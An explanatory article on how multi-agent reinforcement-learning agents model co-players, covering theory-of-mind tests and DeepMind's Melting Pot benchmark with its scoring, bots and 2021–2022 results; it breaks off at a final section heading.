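# How reinforcement-learning agents model and learn from other agents

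## Basic ideas of learning among other agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, usually a simulated world or a game, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. An agent's co-players are the other agents, artificial or human, acting in the same environment.

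A trained agent may work very well with its co-players, but that doesn't establish what it knows about them or how an observer could find out. Researchers have studied these questions by placing trained agents with unfamiliar co-players, training networks to predict what another agent will do, and training agents to learn a task by watching an expert. The experiments share terms from reinforcement learning, game theory and developmental psychology.

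### Reward, policy and memory

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and uses it to update an internal state. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns that state into an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect.

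Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a small foraging game. Two agents move on an 11-by-11 grid. At each step an agent can go up, down, left or right, try to collect an item, or do nothing. Both agents have skill level 1, and the grid holds one item of level 1 and one of level 2. One or more agents can collect an item by standing next to it and trying at the same step, provided their levels add up to at least the item's level. Either agent can therefore collect the level-1 item alone, for a reward of 1/3, while the level-2 item needs both agents and gives each a reward of 1/3. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward fifty steps away counts for about 60 percent of the same reward now, and the agents do best by collecting the items quickly.

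In this version both agents see the whole grid, but in another each agent sees only the squares around it, which is called partial observability. Suppose an agent passed an item a few steps ago and the item now lies just outside its view to the left. The best move may be to go left, but the current observation doesn't show this, so the agent needs memory. In principle it could keep a probability for every possible state of the world and update these by Bayes' rule. Albrecht and colleagues explain that this becomes intractable in complex environments, and harder still with co-players, because the agent would also have to infer their unseen observations and actions. In practice designers often use a recurrent neural network, which passes an internal state from one step to the next and learns what to keep in it. Memory also helps an agent deal with co-players, whose habits show only over time.

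### The partially observable Markov game

The standard mathematical model of such a world is the partially observable Markov game, also known as a partially observable stochastic game. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, the paper that introduced the Melting Pot test suite, define it for $N$ players with these parts:

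- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, each a full description of the world at one moment;
- an observation function $\mathcal{O}(s, i)$, which fixes what player $i$ sees in state $s$;
- a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, from which all players choose simultaneously, giving a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \ldots, a_N)$;
- a transition function $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, the probability that the joint action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$;
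- a reward function $\mathcal{R}(s, \mathbf{a}, i)$, which pays each player individually.

The players have to discover the rules by exploring. Each aims to maximize its own expected discounted reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t^i\right]$, where $r_t^i$ is player $i$'s reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always another's loss, and common-reward if all players receive the same reward. General-sum games put no restriction on the rewards and can mix cooperation with competition.

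Definitions of a policy differ in what information it can use. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) defines the policy as a function of the agent's observation. Leibo and colleagues define it as a function of the agent's whole history of observations and actions, and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) adds past rewards to that history. A policy that depends only on the present observation can respond to a co-player's current position, but it has no record of what the co-player did ten steps ago.

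Nothing in the definition separates co-players from walls and apples, as far as a single agent is concerned. Take the simple case in which everyone sees the full state. Murphy writes the transition function that agent $i$ faces as

$$\mathcal{T}_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, (a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$, and $\pi_j$ is the policy of co-player $j$. The formula averages over everything the co-players might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it. Their policies thus become part of the world's apparent physics. Suppose both foragers stand next to the level-2 item and the co-player tries to collect it with probability 0.9. For the first agent, "collect" works nine times in ten. If more training lowers the co-player's probability to 0.1, the same action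 in the same state works one time in ten, although the rules of the game are what they always were.

When several agents learn at once, each faces a non-stationary environment, one that changes because the others are learning too. Albrecht and colleagues note that the known guarantees of stable learning hold only in restricted kinds of game. An agent can ignore the problem and apply an ordinary single-agent method, treating its co-players as a source of noise (independent learning), or it can try to learn its co-players' policies and reason about them.

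### Self-play and familiar partners

In multi-agent settings, agents usually train by self-play, meeting only copies of themselves or agents trained alongside them. Opponents are then easy to supply, and they improve at the same pace as the learner. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way. Murphy points out that in zero-sum games with no hidden information, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In games with hidden information or general-sum rewards, self-play can instead cycle and produce policies that an opponent easily exploits.

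Cooperation raises a different problem, because agents that train together can learn a convention that other agents don't share. In a simple game, two players each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if they match and nothing if they don't. One pair of agents trained together may settle on A, and another pair on B. Each pair gets a perfect score, but an agent from the first pair earns nothing when it plays with an agent from the second.

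The Stag Hunt shows how agents can also settle on a poor convention during training. Two hunters who both go for the stag earn 4 each, and two who both go for hares earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter 0. Early in training both agents act more or less at random, and against a partner who picks each option half the time, hunting the stag earns 2 on average and hunting hares earns 2.5. Independent learners can therefore shift towards hares, and as one agent hunts hares more often, hares become an even better choice for the other. An agent trained this way will keep hunting hares even with a partner who always hunts the stag, earning 3 when it could earn 4.

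Leibo and colleagues argue that a policy that works against a fixed set of co-players can become useless when the co-players change. Training against several versions of an agent, or against a population of different policies, reduces this overfitting. The policy still depends on how the co-players it trained with happened to behave, and the agent may still meet a co-player whose behavior never came up in training.

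### Meta-learning and the two senses of imitation

An agent that meets a stranger usually cannot stop and retrain, but it can still adapt if its training has prepared it to. Meta-learning aims to provide this preparation by training a network across many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one with its weights fixed. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet et al., 2018) applies the idea to predicting the behavior of other agents. Its network, ToMnet, trains on many agents and gets better at predicting a new agent's behavior from little data. ToMnet's weights come to encode what the agents have in common, which serves as a prior, an expectation held before any evidence. Observations of a particular agent then shape the network's internal activity, which serves as a posterior, the expectation revised by evidence.

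For example, suppose half of all foragers are helpers, who head for the level-2 item in 80 percent of episodes, and the other half are loners, who do so in 20 percent. An observer should at first give a new forager a 50 percent chance of being a helper. That probability rises to 80 percent after one episode in which the forager heads for the level-2 item, and to about 94 percent after two. Meta-training pushes a network towards behaving as if it did this calculation, though it need not do so explicitly. The network's weights stay fixed while it observes the forager, so it can adapt even in a zero-shot test, which allows no further training.

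The word "imitation" causes some confusion in this area because it can mean a training method or a skill. In imitation learning, the training method, developers collect records of an expert's behavior and adjust a network until its actions match. Cicero, a system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy at human level, got its initial policy this way from human games, and self-play then refined it. An agent trained like this reproduces the recorded behavior but may have no tendency to copy someone it meets. An agent with the skill of imitation can follow an expert it meets at test time, when its weights are fixed, and perhaps repeat the behavior later from memory. DeepMind's cultural transmission agents acquired this skill through reinforcement learning.

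Predicting another agent's behavior differs from copying it. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that an observer need not be able to carry out the behavior it predicts. The observer may also know more than the agent it is watching, in which case it has to account for what that agent doesn't know.

### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne test

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to predict, explain and interpret behavior in terms of mental states (Leslie, 1994). A central part of this ability is allowing for what someone else does not know. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees. The best-known test is a short story for children. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. The right answer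 is the basket, and as Leslie (2000) notes, the child must consider both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. Two control questions, where the marble is now and where it was at the start, check that the child has followed the story. Most children pass at about four, and younger ones tend to point to the box. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, add that the ability is not fully stable until five or six.

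The secret transfer in the test addresses an objection that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others raised to Premack and Woodruff, and that Bloom and German (2000) restate in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose an animal sees food in a basket and correctly expects a hungry companion to look there. The animal may have based this prediction on the location of the food, without any idea of what its companion believes. Reasoning from the food's location and reasoning from the companion's beliefs lead to the same prediction as long as those beliefs are true. The predictions differ only when the companion holds a belief that the observer knows is false.

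Bloom and German think that psychologists rely too heavily on the false-belief test. A child has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail a matching task about an outdated photograph, which doesn't involve beliefs. And in one experiment, two-year-olds asking a parent for a toy on a high shelf were more likely to name it and gesture towards it if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there, which suggests some sensitivity to what the parent knew. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a child doesn't understand beliefs, though Bloom and German do regard passing it as informative, in a child or a chimpanzee. A neural network's success is weaker evidence, because the network may have seen thousands of similar scenes in training and learned a pattern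 that has little to do with belief.

### Five ways of responding to a co-player

An agent that shares an environment with other agents might deal with them in any of five ways. Most of the examples use the foraging game.

*Reacting* means treating the co-player as a moving object. The agent steps aside when the object approaches, or tries to collect an item when the object is next to it. The agent does not need to predict what the object will do next.

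*Predicting* means forming an expectation about the co-player's actions. Fictitious play, a classic method, does this by counting past actions. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has played rock in 60 percent of past rounds, the agent assigns a 60 percent chance to rock and picks the best reply. Neural networks can learn much richer predictions, but these too may reflect only regularities in behavior.

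*Attributing* means explaining and predicting a co-player's behavior in terms of its goals and beliefs. An attributing forager would expect its partner to walk to where the partner last saw the item, even if the item is no longer there. This is the kind of theory of mind that the Sally-Anne test measures.

An agent *expects a response* when it takes into account that its co-player's behavior depends on its own. Players in fictitious play don't do this. Murphy notes that each player treats its opponents as if they followed a fixed strategy, even though they are constantly adapting. Albrecht and colleagues observe that in a repeated Stag Hunt, an agent may come to hunt stag more often if it expects that its partner will see this and hunt stag too.

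*Influencing* means choosing an action for its effect on the co-player's beliefs or behavior. In the Melting Pot game Running with Scissors, two players collect rock, paper or scissors items before they confront each other, and each can get some idea of what the other is collecting. Leibo and colleagues point out that this makes feints possible. A player might openly pick up some rock, wait for its opponent to go after paper, and then switch to collecting scissors.

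Influencing another agent and attributing beliefs to it are independent abilities. An agent could influence a co-player by learning how the co-player's moves relate to its own, without representing beliefs, and an observer could attribute beliefs to an agent it never interacts with.

Good performance alone does not show which of the five is going on. Albrecht and colleagues trained two independent learners on the foraging game until they reached the best possible joint behavior, which takes 13 steps. One agent goes straight to the level-2 item and waits there, while the other collects the level-1 item on its way and then joins it. Reacting is enough to explain this behavior, though a spectator would probably say that the first agent is counting on its partner to come. Each agent had learned only a table of values for its own six actions in each state of the grid, from its own rewards, and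 every episode had started from the same positions.

To tell the five apart, an experimenter needs situations in which they lead to different behavior, as the secret transfer does for Sally. The experimenter could replace the partner with one that never comes and measure how long the first agent waits. In Running with Scissors, the experimenter could hide a player from its opponent and check whether the player still feints. If the feints stop, the player's behavior depends on being seen, as influencing would predict. But one would expect the same of a policy that had only learned, over many games, that picking up rock earns more reward when an opponent is in view.

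## How Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar co-players

Melting Pot is DeepMind's suite of games for testing how well agents cope with co-players they did not meet in training. In other branches of machine learning, developers train a system on one set of data and test it on another. This is harder in reinforcement learning, because building a new test environment takes about as much work as making a new computer game. Co-players are part of an agent's environment, so Leibo and colleagues avoid most of that work by creating new tests from the same game with different co-players.

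In Melting Pot, a substrate is the physical part of a game (the map, objects, rules and rewards). The focal population is the group of agents being tested. The background population consists of bots, which are also trained agents, and the focal population meets them only at test time. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population.

### Training without the test bots

Developers have unlimited access to the substrate during training. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) sums up the training rules as "anything goes", provided that nobody trains on the test scenarios. Developers can even show each agent what its co-players see and earn, but this information is unavailable in the test scenarios, so a policy that relies on it will do badly there. In most substrates, an agent sees a small color image of the 11-by-11 squares around it, with nine rows ahead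 and one behind. It can move and turn, and many games add special actions, such as a beam that temporarily removes another player.

Training has to produce a population, which Leibo and colleagues define as a probability distribution over policies. In their experiments, they trained one agent for each player slot, for a billion steps, and gave every agent the same chance of selection at test time. The test draws each focal player independently, so developers cannot rely on a fixed division of labor. In the game Clean Up, for example, seven players each get a reward of 1 for every apple they eat, but apples grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and stop growing beyond a certain level of pollution. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river. Suppose that self-play has produced two agents that always clean and five that always eat, and that the seven do well together. If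 a scenario fills four focal slots by independent draws, the chance that none of those four players is a cleaner is $(5/7)^4$, or about 26 percent.

The test is zero-shot, so the agents don't practice with the bots beforehand, though an agent with memory can still adjust during an episode. Because the substrate is familiar, a drop in performance points to the unfamiliar co-players.

An agent may do well with a stranger because it works out what the stranger is doing, or because its training partners happened to behave much like the stranger at some point. Leibo and colleagues note that, to do well, a population trained by self-play needs to have explored behavior similar to that of the bots.

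### Focal per-capita return

The main measure is the focal per-capita return, the average total reward of the focal players:

$$\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \,:\, c_i = 1} \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}} \big[ R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M}) \big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $f$ is the focal population and $g$ the background population;
- $\mathcal{M}$ is the substrate, which has $N$ player slots;
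- $\mathbf{c} = (c_1, \ldots, c_N)$ specifies who fills each slot, with $c_i = 1$ for a focal player and $c_i = 0$ for a bot;
- $m$ is the number of focal players;
- $\pi_i$ is the policy in slot $i$, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ stands for all $N$ policies together;
- $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over all the policies that could fill the slots, with $f$ supplying the focal players and $g$ the bots;
- $R_i$ is the total reward that player $i$ can expect in an episode.

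In a game with four slots and $\mathbf{c} = (1, 1, 0, 0)$, the two focal players might earn 12 and 8 on average, and the bots 30 and 2. The focal per-capita return is then $(12 + 8)/2 = 10$, because the sum covers only the slots with $c_i = 1$.

### Harm to the background population

Since the bots' rewards don't count, a focal population can raise its score at their expense. Some scenarios require this. In one Clean Up scenario, the bots spend their time cleaning the river and hardly eat, and the focal players do best by eating apples and leaving the cleaning to the bots. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone focal player does best by defecting against seven bots that always cooperate.

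Leibo and colleagues therefore propose secondary measures, on the grounds that the effect on the bots may indicate what trained agents would do to people. One is the average return of the background players. Another is the equality of their positive returns:

$$Q(\mathbf{r}) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} |r_i^+ - r_j^+|}{2m \sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i^+}$$

Here $m$ is the number of background players, and $r_i^+$ is player $i$'s return, or zero if that return is negative. $Q$ equals 1 when all the bots earn the same. Leibo and colleagues say it equals 0 when only one bot earns anything, but the formula then gives $1/m$, or 0.25 for four bots, so comparisons between scenarios with different numbers of bots need some care.

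They tried both measures on ordinary agents and on "prosocial" ones, which had trained on the average reward of all players instead of their own. On average, the bots earned more with prosocial agents, except in chemistry and cooking games where the prosocial agents had not learned the task and so made poor partners. In a version of the game Chicken, the prosocial agents greatly increased the bots' average return but made their returns slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a prosocial player to exploit.

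### Resident, visitor and universalization modes

Melting Pot varies the proportion of focal players. Leibo and colleagues explain why with the example of a self-driving car maker that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority.

In *resident* mode, the focal players outnumber the bots, which tests whether their way of doing things holds up when a few strangers join them. In one of the Clean Up scenarios in version 2.0, six focal players share the river with one bot that cleans only while at least two others are cleaning. If the focal players all leave to eat, the bot does too.

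In *visitor* mode, the bots are in the majority and often follow a convention of their own. Allelopathic Harvest has 348 berry plants, initially split evenly among red, green and blue. Sixteen players can replant unripe berries in another color and eat ripe ones, earning a reward of 2 for a berry of their favorite color and 1 for any other. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability $5 \times 10^{-6} \times b$, where $b$ is the number of plants of its color on the whole map. This probability is 0.00058 when there are 116 plants of each color, and three times as high when all 348 are the same color.

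This makes a single color attractive even to players who prefer another one. When all the plants are unripe, an even mixture yields about 0.20 ripe berries per step across the map, worth about 0.27 to a player who prefers red. An all-green map yields about 0.61 berries, worth 0.61 to the same player, and an all-red map would be worth 1.21. In one version 2.0 scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve bots that mostly plant green. The players cannot outplant the bots, and continuing to try slows ripening for everyone, so they should accept green. In another scenario, the twelve bots mostly plant red, so four players who prefer red can plant it too.

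An agent that always plants red should do well in the second scenario and badly in the first, so comparing an agent's scores in the two gives some indication of whether it adapts to the majority. The comparison is not conclusive, because an agent that never plants and only eats whatever ripens would probably do reasonably well in both without noticing any convention.

In *universalization* mode, the test fills every slot with copies of one policy from the focal population, with no bots, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. In Clean Up, seven copies of one agent would fail if they only ate, because the apples would soon run out, or if they only cleaned, because nobody would eat the apples. The mode exposes agents that depend on others to do a particular job. Because it needs no background population, developers could easily build it into training, so Leibo and colleagues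 value it more for diagnosing failures than for testing generalization. Agapiou and colleagues describe only resident and visitor modes, and their catalogue of scenarios contains no universalization tests.

### How designers build the bots

A designer decides how a bot should behave and then looks for a reward that will produce that behavior. The substrate's software reports events, such as one player zapping another or eating an apple, and the designer can attach rewards to them. This makes bots much easier to train than the focal agents, which learn from images and the game's own rewards. In the team game King of the Hill, for example, designers rewarded some bots only for zapping an opponent out of the game while the bots' team held the hill. These bots learned to wait where their opponents reappear and zap them on arrival.

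Extra rewards can also produce partners for testing a skill that nobody knows how to train. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, two players must each guard one of the two entrances to a room full of apples, and neither may pick so many that the apples stop growing back. Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier work that agents rarely learn to trust each other to do this, so they penalized the bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The bots learned to stay on their own sides, so each guarded its own entrance and harvested its own half sustainably. A focal agent that could trust a partner would be able to rely on such a bot, even though the bot has only learned not to cross the line.

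For behavior that a single reward cannot easily produce, designers use a "puppet", a network that takes a goal as an extra input. The goal enters as a list of zeros with a single one marking the current goal, which the network converts into a set of numbers $e$. The network has several component policies $\pi_z$ and combines them:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z \alpha_z(e) \, \pi_z(a \mid x)$$

where $a$ is an action, $x$ is the observation, and the weights $\alpha_z$ depend on the goal. In training, the goal switches at random intervals and the puppet earns reward for following the current one. A short, hand-written program then chooses the goals during a test, with rules of the form "if this event, run that behaviour". The Clean Up bot that cleans only when others do is a puppet. With rules like this a designer can also build a player that cooperates until someone defects and then defects for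 the rest of the episode.

The bots must also play with unfamiliar agents, since the focal agents they will meet did not exist when they trained. Designers therefore train them with a variety of other agents, including some that pursue the game's ordinary rewards and are likely to resemble the focal population. The last step is quality control, in which each candidate bot plays 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, both familiar and unfamiliar. Designers reject any bot that doesn't show the behavior its reward was meant to produce.

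Scenarios are a limited test of how an agent influences others, because the bots don't learn during the test. A focal agent can change a bot's behavior only by triggering responses the bot already has. For example, a focal agent that gets a puppet to cooperate has met a condition already in the puppet's program.

### Normalized scores

Raw returns are hard to compare, since a good result in one game may be 4 and in another 200. Leibo and colleagues convert them to a scale from 0 to 1:

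$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$R$ is the focal per-capita return of the population under test, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns of any population in the comparison. A random agent and an exploiter are meant to mark the low and high ends of the scale. The random agent ignores what it sees and picks each action with equal probability. The exploiter maximizes its own reward by training directly on the scenario against its bots, which the other agents are not allowed to do. In a 2021 scenario where one agent visits a population of stag hunters, the random agent's return was 2.7, the exploiter's was 65.9 and a standard learning agent's was 34.2. The standard agent's score is $(34.2 - 2.7)/(65.9 - 2.7)$, or about 0.50.

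The scale misleads when either endpoint is poorly chosen. Coins is a two-player game in which a player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin was in the partner's color. Two players who take every coin end up with about zero, much less than they would earn by leaving each other's coins alone. The random agent's return is a large negative number. Suppose it is −200, while a policy that has only learned to grab coins earns 0 and the best policy earns 50. The grabbing policy then scores 0.80. Agapiou and colleagues found spuriously high scores like this in all the Coins scenarios, and saw from watching the agents play that none had learned to cooperate.

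In some other scenarios, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. Agapiou and colleagues list cases in seven groups of games, including Clean Up, Collaborative Cooking and King of the Hill. In these cases, the best ordinary population sets the top of the scale, even if it plays poorly. If the random agent and the exploiter both earn 0 and two other populations earn 1 and 2, those two score 0.5 and 1, even if competent play would earn 50. Adding a better population later would lower both scores, even though neither population had changed.

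Leibo and colleagues give two reasons why exploiters fail. First, an exploiter trained against strong opponents faces experts from its first game, while agents in self-play start with opponents as weak as themselves. Second, where success requires cooperation, several exploiters that each pursue their own reward can ruin the game for one another. In the Clean Up scenario on the list, four focal players have to do all the cleaning while three bots only eat.

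A random agent is usually a reasonable baseline for incompetence, but in some of the Collaborative Cooking scenarios it did better than all the other agents. The bots in those scenarios are competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered with them in the crowded kitchen.

### A worked example with rock, paper and scissors

Running with Scissors belongs to a family of games whose names end in "in the Matrix". They turn a simple table of payoffs into a game on a map. Players walk around and collect items, each of which stands for one of the options in the table, and when one player hits another with a beam, the two collections determine the payoffs. Let $\rho_i$ be the number of items of type $i$ that a player holds. The player's weight on option $i$, and its reward against a co-player with weights $v'$, are

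$$v_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}, \qquad r = v^\top A \, v', \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 & +1 \\ +1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & +1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The rows and columns of $A$ stand for rock, paper and scissors in that order, and its entries are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The reward is the expected value, calculated without sampling an option at random.

Both players start with one item of each type. Suppose one collects three more papers and holds (1, 4, 1), while the other collects three more rocks and holds (4, 1, 1). The first player's weights are 1/6 rock, 4/6 paper and 1/6 scissors, and the second player's are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The paper player's wins have these probabilities:

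- paper against rock, $4/6 \times 4/6 = 16/36$;
- rock against scissors, $1/6 \times 1/6 = 1/36$;
- scissors against paper, $1/6 \times 1/6 = 1/36$.

The probability of a win is therefore 18/36, and the same calculation gives 9/36 for a loss and 9/36 for a draw. In the 2021 version, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so the expected payoff is $18/36 - 9/36 = 0.25$. In version 2.0, a win is worth 10 and a loss −10, so the same two collections give the paper player 2.5.

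More items make for a stronger commitment. An even mixture earns nothing against any opponent in this game, so the three starting items only dilute the rest. If one player has added $k$ papers and the other $l$ rocks, the paper player earns

$$\frac{k}{k+3} \times \frac{l}{l+3}$$

on the 2021 scale. Against an opponent with five extra rocks, one extra paper earns 0.16, three earn 0.31 and five earn 0.39. Waiting therefore pays, but with diminishing returns, and it gives the opponent more time to react.

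Players also do better if they watch the opponent. A player who collects three papers without looking earns 0.25 if the opponent has collected three rocks, 0 against papers and −0.25 against scissors, an average of zero if all three are equally likely. A player who always identifies and counters the opponent's choice earns 0.25 every time. Even a player who is right only 60 percent of the time, with its mistakes evenly divided between the other two options, earns 0.10 on average. Players can't see each other's collections, and in Running with Scissors each sees only a 5-by-5 area, so they have to see the opponent collecting items or notice which items are missing from the map.

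A player can also mislead an opponent that watches it. One scenario uses a "gullible" bot, trained to find the best reply to players who stick to a single option. Suppose the focal player picks up one rock where the bot can see it. The bot then collects three papers and holds (1, 4, 1). The focal player now collects three scissors, holds (2, 1, 4) and earns about 0.14. Without the extra rock, it would have held (1, 1, 4) and earned 0.25. If it had kept collecting rocks and ended with (4, 1, 1), it would have lost 0.25.

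In version 2.0, the two-player game usually continues for more than 50 encounters per episode, so agents can also learn from earlier rounds. One bot always plays the option that would have beaten the focal player's last choice. If the focal player chose rock, the bot plays paper next, so the focal player should switch to scissors. The bot then plays rock, which the focal player should answer with paper, and then scissors, which it should answer with rock. A focal player that cycles through rock, scissors and paper in this order beats the bot without ever observing it.

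Agapiou and colleagues make this shortcut harder to use in another scenario. The focal player meets the same kind of bot with probability 1/4, and otherwise meets a bot that changes its choice after the first encounter and then keeps the new one. Against this second bot, the cycle wins, draws and loses equally often, so the focal player has to find out which kind of bot it faces. Success here is better evidence of adapting to a co-player than success against one predictable bot, though an agent could still succeed by learning which reply works after each pattern of past moves.

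### Version 2.0, roles and omissions

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) counted 21 substrates and over 85 scenarios in *Melting Pot*, DeepMind's announcement of the suite. Version 2.0 has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios (over 256, according to Google DeepMind's code page for the project). It replaced all the original substrates, bots and scenarios with new versions, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*. A score from 2021 is therefore not directly comparable with a later one, even when the game has kept its name.

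Version 2.0 also introduced roles, which let players in the same game see different things and take different actions. Developers train a policy for each role that a substrate allows, without knowing which roles the test scenario will assign. In the predator-prey games, for example, predators are faster than their prey but tire sooner, and prey can take refuge in tall grass. In Daycare, one player is a parent and the other a child. The child can eat only one kind of fruit and can't reach the trees. The parent can reach everything but can't tell which kind the child can eat, so the child has to show the parent, for instance by repeatedly trying to pick a fruit that is out of reach.

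No game in the suite lets players talk freely, so an agent cannot ask an unfamiliar player what it plans to do, make a promise or explain a mistake. Trade offers and votes are about as close as the games come to conversation. In the trading game Fruit Market, players can offer a certain number of apples for a certain number of bananas. In Hidden Agenda, a game about finding an impostor, they can vote to remove someone and see how the others are voting. Leibo and colleagues named communication and language as the largest area of research that the original suite left out, and said that later scenarios could include it. They also left out turn-based games and games that involve physics.

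The suite also does little to test long relationships, because episodes last at most a few thousand steps and the focal agents' weights don't change between episodes. All the co-players in the scenarios are bots. Google DeepMind provides scripts that let a person play some of the substrates with a keyboard, but the standard score doesn't involve human players.

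## What agents have scored in Melting Pot and what the scores show

### The 2021 and 2022 benchmarks

Leibo and colleagues ran the first Melting Pot benchmark in 2021 with three learning algorithms. A3C was an established, off-the-shelf method, and V-MPO was a newer one with some of the best results on single-agent tests. Only OPRE was designed for multi-agent games. Each algorithm produced one population per substrate, and every agent trained for a billion steps.

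V-MPO had the best average score, followed by OPRE and A3C. The three scored similarly in games that mix cooperation and competition, but V-MPO did better in competitive games. In one King of the Hill scenario, V-MPO's team scored 628, while A3C's team scored -895 and a team of random agents scored -991.

The order changed a year later, when Agapiou and colleagues trained three populations per substrate for version 2.0, again for a billion steps per agent. ACB, a modified version of A3C, came first, V-MPO second and OPRE last. They attribute the change mainly to PopArt, which rescales an agent's estimates of future reward so that the same training settings work in games with very different payoffs. In 2021 only V-MPO had it. If they are right, V-MPO's original lead had little to do with social skill. They also warn that they did not tune the algorithms carefully and that the results are only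 a rough guide to what off-the-shelf methods can do.

In 2022, scores stayed very close to random in three groups of games: Collaborative Cooking, Running with Scissors and Capture the Flag. Raw scores can be misleading, as in the 2021 cooking results. In the version where a counter divides the kitchen, every population scored 0 in self-play because none had learned to cook. In one scenario with competent bots, the same populations scored between 125 and 212. The bots were evidently doing the cooking, since a random agent scored 199.

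In Territory: Rooms, A3C agents did well with each other but lost most of their reward when surrounded by unfamiliar bots. Nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward by claiming walls, which an attacker can permanently destroy. The A3C population earned 236 per player in self-play and 186 when one aggressive bot joined eight of its agents. A single A3C agent among eight aggressive bots earned only 27. An exploiter trained directly on that last scenario earned 273, so the same algorithm could learn a much better policy. Leibo and colleagues designed these scenarios to detect populations that settle into a peaceful division of the map and forget how to defend themselves.

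### Why shared reward often failed with strangers

Leibo and colleagues' "prosocial" populations, which trained on the average reward of all players, often did very well together but badly with unfamiliar players. This happened in Commons Harvest: Open, where apples grow in patches and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. The table gives the raw average return per focal player in self-play and in two scenarios with bots that strip the patches and zap other players.

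| Population | Self-play | Two bots | Six bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, own reward | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| A3C, shared reward | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| OPRE, own reward | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| OPRE, shared reward | 64.0 | 23.7 | 10.4 |
| V-MPO, own reward | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| V-MPO, shared reward | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Random agent | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

The selfish agents earned about 16 in every setting. In self-play, this was little more than half of what random agents earned, presumably because random agents move aimlessly and leave some apples to regrow. The selfish agents' steady scores do not show that they adapted to the bots, because they were already destroying the orchard themselves and the bots could do little further damage.

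The agents trained with shared reward learned to leave some apples unpicked, and in self-play they scored three to four times as much as the selfish agents. When greedy bots were present, the bots took the apples these agents left. Two bots were enough to eliminate A3C's gain, though OPRE and V-MPO kept part of theirs. With six bots, all three shared-reward populations scored lower than their selfish counterparts.

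Leibo and colleagues explain this as overfitting. A prosocial agent meets only cooperators in self-play, so it never learns how to respond to a defector. Their results for Stag Hunt partly fit this account. In self-play, prosocial OPRE earned 41.6 and selfish OPRE earned 29.5. When one agent joined seven bots that hunt hares, the prosocial version earned only 2.4, while the selfish version earned 26.4. But the prosocial agent also did worse among seven bots that cooperate by hunting the stag, earning 16.4 compared with the selfish agent's 34.1. The cause may be a second problem that Leibo and colleagues mention, the "lazy agent". When eight players share their rewards equally, each receives an eighth of what the others earn even if it does nothing. An agent that relies on this share can look successful in its own population but earn little when it has to collect rewards itself.

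The exception was Clean Up, where all three selfish populations earned 0.0 in self-play because nobody cleaned the river and no apples grew. The prosocial populations earned 36.9 (A3C), 72.8 (OPRE) and 188.6 (V-MPO). In one scenario where the selfish populations and the exploiter all earned nothing, the prosocial ones earned 3.5 to 28.4. Shared reward helps in this game because an agent that cleans shares in the reward when others eat apples.

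In 2022, prosocial agents again did best in Clean Up, and also in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, and two versions of Commons Harvest, including the open one. Version 2.0 had new bots and scenarios as well as changes to the algorithms, so it is hard to say why prosocial agents did best in more games. On average, they did worse than selfish agents in both years. Both teams conclude that an agent would have to balance self-interest and cooperation according to the situation to do well across the suite.

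### RPM and a more recent method

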